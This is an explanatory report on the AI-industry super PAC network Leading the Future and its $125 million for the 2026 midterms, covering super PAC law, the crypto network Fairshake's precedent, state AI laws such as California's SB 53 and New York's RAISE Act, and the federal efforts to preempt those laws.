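# Leading the Future, the AI-industry super PAC, and its $125 million for the 2026 midterms

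## Super PACs and the crypto industry's example

Leading the Future is a network of US political committees that wants Congress to set a national standard for artificial intelligence that would override state AI laws. Most of its money comes from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. In January 2026 it announced that it had raised $125 million for that year's midterm elections, including pledges that donors had not yet paid.

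Leading the Future's founders took their method from the cryptocurrency industry, whose political network, Fairshake, spent about $135 million on the 2024 elections and gained a reputation for deciding who sits in Congress. Whether Fairshake earned that reputation matters for judging Leading the Future. The rules on outside money explain why both networks are structured as they are, so this section covers those rules first.

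### What a super PAC may do

American law treats contributions to candidates very differently from independent spending on elections. Corporations and unions may not give to federal candidates from their own treasuries, but they may set up a political action committee, or PAC, to collect contributions from executives, shareholders or union members. An individual can give a PAC at most $5,000 a year, and the PAC can give a candidate at most $5,000 per election, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024).

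In January 2010 the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* that corporations may spend as much as they like on their own campaign speech. (The FEC is the Federal Election Commission, which collects federal campaigns' financial reports and enforces the law in civil cases.) The plaintiff, a nonprofit corporation, had wanted to pay cable companies to offer its film about Hillary Clinton on demand shortly before the 2008 primaries. Government may limit contributions because a contribution can buy a favour. The majority reasoned that spending not arranged with the candidate carries no such danger, so government cannot limit it on that ground. The ruling left in place the ban on corporate contributions to candidates (FEC, 2010) and the duty to disclose.

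Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court struck down the $5,000 cap on contributions to groups that only spend independently of candidates, now known as super PACs. It held that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can contributions that fund only such spending, so the cap violates the First Amendment. The court kept the reporting rules because, according to the FEC's summary (2010), the public has an interest in knowing who funds speech about a candidate. Super PACs may not give money to candidates, but they may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other committees. The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists the exceptions as foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations.

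Super PACs instead make independent expenditures. The FEC's *Making independent expenditures* defines an independent expenditure as payment for a communication that expressly urges the election or defeat of an identifiable candidate and is not made in cooperation with, or at the suggestion of, any candidate or party. The phrase "Smith for Congress" is express advocacy. An ad without such words also qualifies if a reasonable person could read it only as a call to elect or defeat someone, regardless of what the ad's maker intended.

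An ad counts as coordinated with a campaign if it meets three conditions. Someone other than the campaign pays for it, its content falls within certain categories (such as naming a House candidate in the candidate's own district within 90 days of the election), and some conduct connects the payer and the campaign. That conduct can be a request from the candidate, the candidate's involvement in choosing the audience or timing, or the use of a shared consultant who worked for the campaign within the previous 120 days and uses information learned there. No agreement is required. The exceptions are broad, though. Using material from a candidate's public website generally does not count as coordination, and one consulting firm may serve both the campaign and the super PAC if a written firewall policy keeps the two teams from sharing information. An ad that meets all three conditions is treated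 as an in-kind contribution, which a super PAC may not make.

These rules did not change in 2026. In June the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates, but the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) pointed out that super PACs and other outside groups still may not coordinate their spending with candidates. The live challenge to *SpeechNow* comes from Maine, whose voters capped gifts to super PACs in 2024. A district court blocked the cap, and Davis (2026) reported in *How the Supreme Court campaign finance ruling is altering Maine's ongoing legal battle* that the committees that sued over it now argue that the June ruling confirms their case.

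### What committees must disclose

In an election year, a super PAC reports its receipts and spending quarterly or monthly. The FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports* calendar set 31 January as the deadline for the 2025 accounts. The last regular report before the vote was due on 22 October and covered the period to 14 October. The next was due on 3 December, so a donation made in the final three weeks could go undisclosed until a month after the election.

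Spending becomes public sooner. According to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, a committee that spends $10,000 or more on a race must report it within 48 hours. In the last 20 days before the vote, it must report spending of $1,000 or more within 24 hours. Each ad must also name whoever paid for it.

A pledge appears in FEC filings only once the donor pays, so an announced total and a filed total can be far apart and both be accurate. The FEC's *Top 50 Independent Expenditure-Only Political Committees (Super PACs) by Receipts* (2026) lists $50.3 million in 2025 receipts for Leading the Future's main committee, which ranked sixth in the country. Fairshake ranked first, with $132.8 million.

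Both networks also use 501(c)(4)s, nonprofits named after a section of the tax code. A 501(c)(4) may campaign as long as campaigning is not its primary activity. How to measure "primary" is unclear, and the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity* records criticism of the tax authorities for never settling it. A 501(c)(4) reports large donors to the tax authorities but does not have to identify them to the public. If it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report names the nonprofit but not the nonprofit's donors. The four main super PACs working to elect Democrats and Republicans to Congress raised $197.7 million this way between January 2025 and June 2026, according to Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* (2026).

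To enforce the law, the FEC needs four of its six commissioners, and it lost that quorum in May 2025, according to the Brennan Center's *Money in Politics Roundup* (2025). CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reported that the agency had two members in October 2026. Three days after the election, former Republican commissioners were still urging the Senate to confirm President Trump's nominees (Greenwood, *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*, 2026). Without a quorum, the agency cannot hold hearings, write rules or penalise anyone. The law stays in force, and a restored commission can enforce it later, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Justice Department can still prosecute crimes.

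### Fairshake in 2024

In many House districts, one party is so strong that its nominee is almost certain to win in November, so that party's primary decides who holds the seat. Outside money can have the most effect in these primaries because fewer people vote, the candidates' shared party label gives voters less to tell them apart, and many candidates are little known and poorly funded. A million dollars of advertising can transform such a race but would barely affect a Senate campaign in a swing state. The seat also stays with the same party whoever wins the primary, so neither party's leaders have much cause to be angry with the donor.

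Members of both parties in Congress worked together on crypto bills until the exchange FTX collapsed just before the 2022 elections. Many Democrats then saw the industry as a danger to consumers, while Republicans grew angry at the Securities and Exchange Commission's hard line against it, Fortune (2024) reported. The industry responded by funding Fairshake, a super PAC, to win allies in Congress. Fairshake's top donors in 2024 were the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz, according to White (2026), who writes a newsletter on the industry's politics. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $70 million to crypto super PACs in that cycle, according to the Brennan Center.

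Fairshake had two affiliated committees, Defend American Jobs for Republicans and Protect Progress for Democrats, so the network could work in either party's primaries under a suitable name. By the spring of 2024 the three committees had raised over $102 million, more than half of it directly from companies, according to *Cryptobros United* by the consumer group Public Citizen. "Money moves the needle," Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, told the news site Axios.

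The network became known through California's Senate primary, where it spent $10 million on ads attacking the Democrat Katie Porter, who lost. It spent $2 million opposing Jamaal Bowman, a New York congressman who also lost his primary, and $1.5 million helping the Republican Jim Justice win his in West Virginia, by White's tally. Its largest expense in the general election was $40 million to support Bernie Moreno, the Republican who unseated Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. It also spent $10 million each on two Democratic Senate candidates, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona.

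The partisan fight in Ohio also turned a donor against Fairshake. Ron Conway, a Silicon Valley investor and major Democratic donor, had given the group $500,000. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reports that Fairshake bought $12 million of ads against Brown shortly before Conway was to meet the Senate's Democratic leader about crypto legislation. Conway responded with a furious email breaking with the group.

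Many of Fairshake's ads did not mention crypto. One called a candidate a "liar" and a "bully" and falsely suggested that the candidate had taken money from the drug and oil industries, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* (2025). Few voters choose a senator based on digital asset policy, so an ad meant to sway them has to be about something else, but politicians can still see who paid for it. A person familiar with the network's approach told the New Yorker that it would help friends of crypto, but "if you are anti we will tear you apart". A Coinbase employee told the magazine that the aim was "hitting politicians where they are most sensitive—reelection".

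The threat works because a member of Congress who resists the industry wins few votes and risks an eight-figure campaign against them, while going along requires giving up little, at least while the public is not paying attention. Heavy spending against one candidate, such as Porter, can also warn hundreds of legislators on whom the network never has to spend anything. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen acknowledged that corporations had long rewarded friends and threatened critics, but he thought crypto was new in how much it raised directly from companies and how openly it used the fund as a warning.

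### The 91% win rate

After the election, Fairshake advertised a 91% win rate, which is little evidence of its power. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) calls the strategy behind it "back the winners", in which the network spreads fairly small sums over many candidates who were going to win anyway, rewarding their loyalty and raising its win rate. Fairshake supported 56 candidates for Congress in 2024, largely in primaries in safe districts (Cryptonewz, 2024).

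Suppose a super PAC backs 50 candidates. It gives $100,000 each to 45 candidates in safe seats and $5 million each to five in close races. All 45 candidates in safe seats win, and four of the other five lose.

| | Races | Wins | Money spent | Money spent on winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe seats | 45 | 45 | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Competitive races | 5 | 1 | $25 million | $5 million |
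| Total | 50 | 46 | $29.5 million | $9.5 million |

The PAC can announce a 92% win rate, but it lost 80% of the races where its money might have mattered and spent about two-thirds of its money on candidates who lost.

In general, if *s* is the share of certain winners on the list and *p* is the win rate in the remaining races, the overall rate is *s* + (1 − *s*)*p*. With *s* at 0.9, losing every remaining race yields 90% and winning them all yields 100%. A PAC with no influence that picked its five competitive candidates by coin toss should expect 95%. White's count of Fairshake's 2026 races follows the same pattern, with 74 wins from 74 among favourites and 10 from 18 in competitive contests, again about 91% overall.

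Wins in competitive races are better evidence that a donor's money changed the result, but they aren't proof, since a donor can pick the stronger candidate there as well. Gallego was ahead in polls and prediction markets in Arizona. Fairshake took credit for Brown's defeat, announcing that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate", but Brown was a Democrat in a state that Trump carried comfortably on the same ballot. Porter lost her primary after $10 million of attack ads, and it is impossible to know whether she would have lost without them.

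Other groups often spent in the same races as Fairshake. Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* quotes a person with direct knowledge of Fairshake's deliberations, who said it was "pretty much just drafting off of" AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby. The same article also offers the best evidence that Fairshake had real influence. In close House races in Arizona, Texas and Washington, Fairshake spent earlier and far more than AIPAC, and Semafor judged its role pivotal. A handful of House seats is a respectable return on Fairshake's spending, but much less than the 91% figure suggests.

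### What crypto got from Congress

By August 2025, Transformer was describing an "exceedingly pro-crypto Congress" that had already begun passing bills to help the industry. The best known was the GENIUS Act of July 2025, which set federal rules for stablecoins, tokens whose value is tied to the dollar. Transformer thought it likely that Fairshake's record had persuaded many politicians to go easy on crypto. White, a critic of the industry, likewise attributes much of its leverage to lawmakers' fear of its dominance. If that is right, the win rate itself helped the industry, because legislators who believe a super PAC almost never loses will act on that belief regardless of how it achieved its record.

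Fear of this kind does not appear in FEC reports. If a senator drops an objection to a crypto bill to avoid a $10 million attack, the attack never happens, and from outside the senator looks just like one who changed their mind on the merits. Telling the two apart would require something like comparing members who had reason to fear a challenge with similar members who did not, before and after 2024. The New Yorker's sources were close to the campaign and had reason to think the money worked, or to want others to think so.

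Much else changed at the same time. Republicans won the presidency and the Senate, Trump and his family invested in crypto, and the industry lobbied heavily on top of its election spending. Some of the support in 2025 may also have been a return of the bipartisan interest that existed before FTX failed. Fairshake probably helped, perhaps a great deal with Democrats, who had come to find it easier to oppose the industry than to support it, but the number of votes it changed is unknown.

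Claypool nevertheless expected other industries to copy the method, according to Transformer. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with the same combination of super PACs and 501(c)(4)s, as Moore noted. Fairshake's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, was one of its two leaders, and even Conway returned as a donor. The new network, however, objected mainly to the AI bills that state legislatures had begun to pass.

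## State AI laws and the attempts to override them in 2025

In July 2025, a month before Leading the Future launched, the Senate voted 99–1 to reject a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The network wants a single national standard instead of state laws. AI companies could then face strict rules, light ones or almost none, depending on what the standard contained and how much state law it displaced.

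### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds judges in every state to follow it, even when state law conflicts with it. When federal law displaces state law, lawyers call it preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, divides preemption into two types.

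In express preemption, a federal statute or regulation specifies which state laws it displaces. In implied preemption, courts infer the displacement from the federal law's structure and purpose. They may find that federal regulation of a field is so pervasive, or the federal interest in it so dominant, that states have no room to add anything, as with nuclear safety. They may also find a conflict, either because nobody could comply with both laws or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

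Which state laws a federal statute overrides therefore depends largely, but not entirely, on its wording. Congress can add a savings clause to protect certain state laws, and a court can find that a statute preempts state law even where it does not expressly say so. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that federal car safety rules blocked certain state-law suits that the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover. The Court has sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety, but Adkins and colleagues note that it has applied this presumption inconsistently.

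Federal rules can act as a floor or a ceiling for state rules. Suppose Congress required AI developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and one state required reports within 72 hours. If the federal rule is a floor, like the federal minimum wage, states may demand more, and developers must meet the 72-hour deadline in that state. If it is a ceiling, states may not go further, and developers have 15 days everywhere. A moratorium stops states from enforcing their own rules but does not create a federal one, so developers in this example would not have to report at all.

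### What the state laws require

States had nearly 100 AI laws by July 2025, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The best-known laws at issue that year came from California, New York and Colorado. California and New York regulated the developers of the most powerful models because those models might cause catastrophes, while Colorado addressed discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending.

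California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It covers "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If a developer of these models has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

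SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The law also protects employees who warn of such dangers. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), does not forbid companies from releasing dangerous models, but the state can fine a large company that breaks its own framework.

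New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress. The bill prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul objected in her approval message that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025).

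Hochul proposed replacing almost the entire bill with the text of SB 53. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislators at first refused, then negotiated some of their provisions back in. These included a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which applies even when a developer only has reason to believe an incident has occurred. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December on the understanding that the legislature would pass the agreed changes, which she signed in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

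| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as signed and amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Same as SB 53 |
| Harm that counts as a catastrophe | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
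| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing unsafe models | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The change from computing costs to revenue also matters because an AI company can raise billions from investors and train a very powerful model before it earns much money. The bill as passed would have covered such a company, but the final law imposes only the lighter duties on it that apply to every frontier developer.

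Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, would have applied to a much wider range of businesses. It required both the developers of "high-risk" AI systems and the organisations using them to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also required annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. A bank using AI to assess loan applications could therefore have had duties under the law even if it had never trained a model. Morrison Foerster (2026) reported that Colorado replaced the act with a lighter law in May 2026, weeks before the act was due to take effect.

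### The moratorium in the budget bill

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill containing much of President Trump's agenda. Section 43201(c) provided that "no state or political subdivision may enforce any law or regulation" regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) emphasises that the moratorium would have blocked state laws whether or not they conflicted with any federal rule, and that it offered no federal oversight in their place. He thought it strained the constitutional limits on preemption, though no court had to decide the question.

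The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May. By then its drafters had limited the moratorium to AI systems in interstate commerce and exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. States still could not have enforced laws that rely on civil penalties, such as the later SB 53 and RAISE Act.

Supporters of the ban favored the budget bill because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. But the Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget out of such bills. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. States would have to pause their AI regulation to qualify for a share of $500 million in new broadband grants. The Senate parliamentarian accepted this version.

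Many Republicans opposed the AI provision in Trump's tax bill. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. Some Republican senators thought their own states had valuable AI laws and disliked the threat to popular internet grants, Axios (2025) reported. Others feared that the measure would allow deepfakes to spread, endanger jobs and infringe states' rights, according to The Markup (2025). Microsoft, Meta and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

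Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican concerned about state laws on children's safety and privacy, negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July.

Fewer senators opposed preemption than the 99-1 vote suggests. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no, so Cruz voted to remove his own measure. Once the compromise collapsed and the provision was certain to fail, its supporters had little reason to go on record for it. Cantwell herself said the vote would allow senators to work together on a federal framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The provision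 would have banned state regulation without federal rules to replace it, so its defeat left open whether the Senate would accept a federal standard.

### The attempt through the defence bill

Supporters of preemption kept trying. In September, Representative Baumgartner introduced the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), which combined a temporary moratorium with a national framework and a federal action plan. In November, Trump said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

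Republican leaders looked to add preemption to the defence authorisation bill, which can carry unrelated provisions because Congress passes it every year. But lawmakers declined to include preemption, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026). They left it out without a vote, so there is no tally of opponents to compare with July's.

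Unlike the budget bill, the defence bill needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Republicans could not pass it alone. They were also still divided over blocking state AI laws. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had objected to Congress blocking state regulation without offering a "coherent regulatory scheme" of its own, according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025). Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, wanted an alternative that would protect children as well as American competitiveness.

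### What the executive order could do

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, he called for "a minimally burdensome national standard" and, until Congress passed one, told federal agencies to act against state laws his administration considered excessive.

The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary had 90 days to identify states with "onerous" AI laws and make them ineligible for some broadband money, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides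 state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

None of this repealed a state law. DeSantis wrote that "an executive order doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action" (MultiState, 2025). A president can direct federal agencies, but preemption must come from the Constitution, a statute or a regulation that Congress has authorised. The task force would have to persuade judges, one law at a time, that a state was unconstitutionally regulating interstate commerce or contradicting an existing federal rule. Farmer, of the law firm Wilson Elser, expected case-by-case litigation, and Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that the administration's legal theories could face significant obstacles in court.

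The agencies' power to override state laws was also doubtful. The Vermont Legislature's *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presentation for state lawmakers, notes that Congress gave the FCC authority over telecommunications but no clear authority over AI development. It concludes that the FTC's ban on deception probably preempts a state AI law only if the law requires unfair or deceptive conduct.

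In his order, Trump named only Colorado as an example, arguing that its law might force models to produce false results to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) defines algorithmic discrimination as "*unlawful* differential treatment or impact" (Trump omitted the first word), so a difference between groups would not have been enough to break the law. Companies might still have adjusted their systems out of caution, but the order contains no evidence that any had.

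The threat to withhold money could work even if the lawsuits failed, since a state might weaken a bill to protect its grants. Hochul still signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after the order.

In the order, Trump also asked two White House advisers to draft a federal law preempting state AI laws that conflicted with his policy. Their draft was to exempt state laws on child safety, most laws on data centres, and rules for states' own use of AI. The child safety exemption addressed one of the main complaints that had defeated the moratorium.

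### Arguments for a single standard

The usual argument for overriding state AI laws is that 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow. Each state can define "AI system" differently and require its own audits and reports, and a company selling nationwide has to track all of them. The more than 1,000 AI bills that MultiState counted in state legislatures in 2025, a figure supporters often cite, are a poor measure of what a company has to do, because most bills never become law and many AI laws concern narrow subjects such as deepfakes. Trump's order includes no estimate of compliance costs.

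For the largest developers, California's and New York's rules are now similar. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests that the changes may ease compliance across states. A developer could meet both states' reporting deadlines by following New York's 72-hour limit. It would still have to deal with two regulators, and New York requires an ownership filing that California does not. These differences are a nuisance for a company with $500 million in revenue, but hardly a serious obstacle. The argument for overriding state laws would be much stronger if another 20 states each added their own variations.

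Trump's order emphasises the burden on start-ups, which have fewer lawyers and less money. This argument has force against laws like Colorado's, which reached far beyond the leading AI companies, but little against SB 53. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model is not a frontier developer under that law, and a small company that trains a frontier model has lighter duties and faces none of the civil penalties in the table.

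A more persuasive argument is that one state's laws affect the others. "AI doesn't understand state borders," Senator Bernie Moreno told Fortune (2025). A developer will not train one model for California and another for Texas, so the strictest large state can set the rules for the whole country. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described New York and California as setting de facto national rules for frontier companies. Voters in the other 48 states have no say in those rules. The RAISE Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York, but that includes almost every major model. Defenders of state regulation can reply that Congress can replace these rules with national ones if its members agree on them.

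Federal regulators may also have more expertise. Few states can hire many people who know how to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. California assigned its emergency services office to receive incident reports, while New York had to create a new office in its financial regulator. A federal agency could pool scarce specialists and see classified information. In 2025, however, no federal agency had the job of enforcing comparable rules.

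Finally, supporters warn that regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Trump wrote that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win a race with adversaries. How much a law slows a company depends on what it requires. According to the findings in SB 53, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly made their existing practice compulsory. The original RAISE Act's ban on releasing certain models could have delayed a product. That bill's computing threshold would also have covered Chinese developers with low revenue, as Route Fifty pointed out. The final version, which was more favorable to industry, is less likely to cover them.

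### Arguments for state regulation

Critics of preemption in 2025 most often objected that there was no federal law to replace the state laws. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) presents SB 53 as filling a gap left by Congress. Branch wrote in Public Citizen's *Stop AI Preemption* that the moratorium would remove protections in healthcare, housing, policing and education. The objection is decisive against a moratorium but much weaker against a federal law with strong rules of its own, which several opponents of the moratorium said they wanted.

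Adkins and colleagues cite the legal scholar Roderick Hills, who argued that state regulation makes Congress a more honest and accountable regulator. By that reasoning, AI companies facing a growing number of state laws have a reason to accept some federal rules in exchange for uniformity. They lose that reason if Congress blocks state laws before setting federal rules. The risk of leaving state laws in place is that Congress never acts and the patchwork keeps growing.

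A second argument is that states can try different policies and learn from each other. Hung gives the example of Portland, Oregon, which restricted private companies' use of facial recognition in places open to the public. Other cities can see how that works before copying it. Such experiments are less informative about catastrophic risks, because no one can tell which state prepared best for a disaster that has never happened. States could still learn which incident reports are useful, or whether a 72-hour deadline produces worse reports than a 15-day one.

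Both sides can cite Colorado. The state passed an ambitious law, found it too burdensome and replaced it, correcting a mistake without a federal ban. But businesses had spent two years preparing for duties that never took effect, and nobody learned whether those duties would have reduced discrimination. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had supported the moratorium, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group.

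States can also respond to new harms more quickly than Congress. Cantwell pointed to their laws on robocalls and deepfakes. Congress is not always slow, and in 2025 it passed a bipartisan bill against the distribution of intimate images, including AI-generated ones. Speed can also produce vague laws, and Hochul complained that the RAISE Act was vague. But New York fixed the law within ten months of passing it, while Congress spent 2025 arguing about preemption without agreeing on a federal standard.

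Much of the disagreement is about which state laws a federal law would preempt. Congress could create a single national standard by copying SB 53 into federal law and blocking only state laws on catastrophic risk. New York would then lose its 72-hour deadline, but states could still regulate discrimination by AI systems. Congress could also create a single standard by copying SB 53 and blocking every state law regulating AI, but protections against discrimination would then disappear with nothing to replace them, as under the moratorium.

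## The launch of Leading the Future, August to December 2025

Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported a moratorium on state AI laws before the Senate rejected it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez noted in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (2025). On 25 August 2025, eight weeks after that vote, Leading the Future announced that it had "more than $100 million in initial funding already committed" to elect politicians friendlier to the industry. But of its largest donors, only Andreessen and Horowitz had paid anything by then, $12.5 million each, according to the donation dates in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of political spending.

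### What the network said it wanted

In its launch announcement, which Georgia CEO reprinted as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), Leading the Future promised to keep the United States ahead in AI and to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China pull ahead. The network's super PACs would support and oppose candidates of both parties, in primaries as well as general elections. Its nonprofits would develop policy, publish scorecards on legislators, organise supporters and answer critics. The network would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. New York and California were then the states closest to regulating frontier models.

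The announcement did not mention preemption or any particular bill, but the network's leaders complained to the Wall Street Journal of a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation". By early 2026 their spokesman, Jesse Hunt, was promising to back politicians who would establish "a clear, consistent national framework", according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*.

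Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement*, which covers the period to March 2026, found no concrete details from Leading the Future or its affiliates about what that framework would require of AI companies. A politician who agreed to support a national standard would not have known what it would require. The backers' history suggested they would favour light rules. Andreessen Horowitz had supported the moratorium, and the Journal expected the network to side mostly with David Sacks, the White House adviser who had also backed it.

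### The leaders and Chris Lehane

Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run the network. Moffatt, a Republican, was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and founded Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee. Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo, both New York Democrats. He had been a spokesman for Fairshake since 2023, according to Moore.

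The staff below them came largely from Moffatt's side. Nathan Leamer, who runs the nonprofit Build American AI, is a former vice president of Targeted Victory. Jill Barclay, listed in company filings as Build American AI's president, was a managing director at Targeted Victory. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* also found a former Targeted Victory executive lobbying on AI for Andreessen Horowitz.

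The role of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, is disputed. Lehane worked in the Clinton White House, helped Airbnb fight local housing rules and then devised much of the crypto industry's strategy for the 2024 elections. Lapowsky reported in *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight* that Leading the Future's founders created it with Lehane's input. Lehane held talks before the launch with Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, according to The Washington Times' *Leading the Future*, which takes its summary from Wikipedia.

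An OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer that Lehane "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up" but was no longer involved. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* also reports a belief in AI policy circles that Lehane chose Vlasto as co-leader. Neither OpenAI nor the network denied this when asked. The claim is plausible, since both men worked on the crypto campaign, but it is unconfirmed.

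OpenAI stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, that it had never donated to a super PAC, that Brockman and his wife Anna supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that it did not run the network or have any inside view of its work. These statements could all be true even if Lehane helped design the network a year earlier.

It is harder to reconcile with what Leamer had told Transformer in May. He named OpenAI as one of four entities funding his project and wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with Moffatt and Vlasto rather than with him. Hunt replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made the decisions. Leamer may have named OpenAI when the money came from its president. OpenAI is not among the top donors in the super PACs' filings, but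 Leamer's own organisation, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI gave it money.

### How the money moves

| Organisation | Type | Role | Beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | Raises most of the money and funds the others | Launched August 2025 |
| American Mission | Super PAC | Supports Republicans | Registered August 2025 |
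| Think Big | Super PAC | Supports and opposes Democrats | Registered October 2025 |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) | Runs issue ads and recruits supporters | First large campaign November 2025 |
| Building the Future | Super PAC | Supports candidates who favour data centres | Announced August 2026 |

Most donors give to the lead committee, which passes the money to Think Big or American Mission to buy ads. In the second quarter of 2026, Leading the Future sent each of them $10 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The two affiliates depend on these transfers. Over the whole election cycle, they spent $35 million between them but raised less than $6 million of their own, according to Citation Needed.

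Citation Needed argues that these layers obscure where the money comes from. That is true for a voter, who sees only the name "Think Big" at the end of an ad. But someone who reads the FEC reports can trace Think Big's money to Leading the Future and then to Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. Only money that passed through the nonprofit can't be traced to its donors.

### Build American AI

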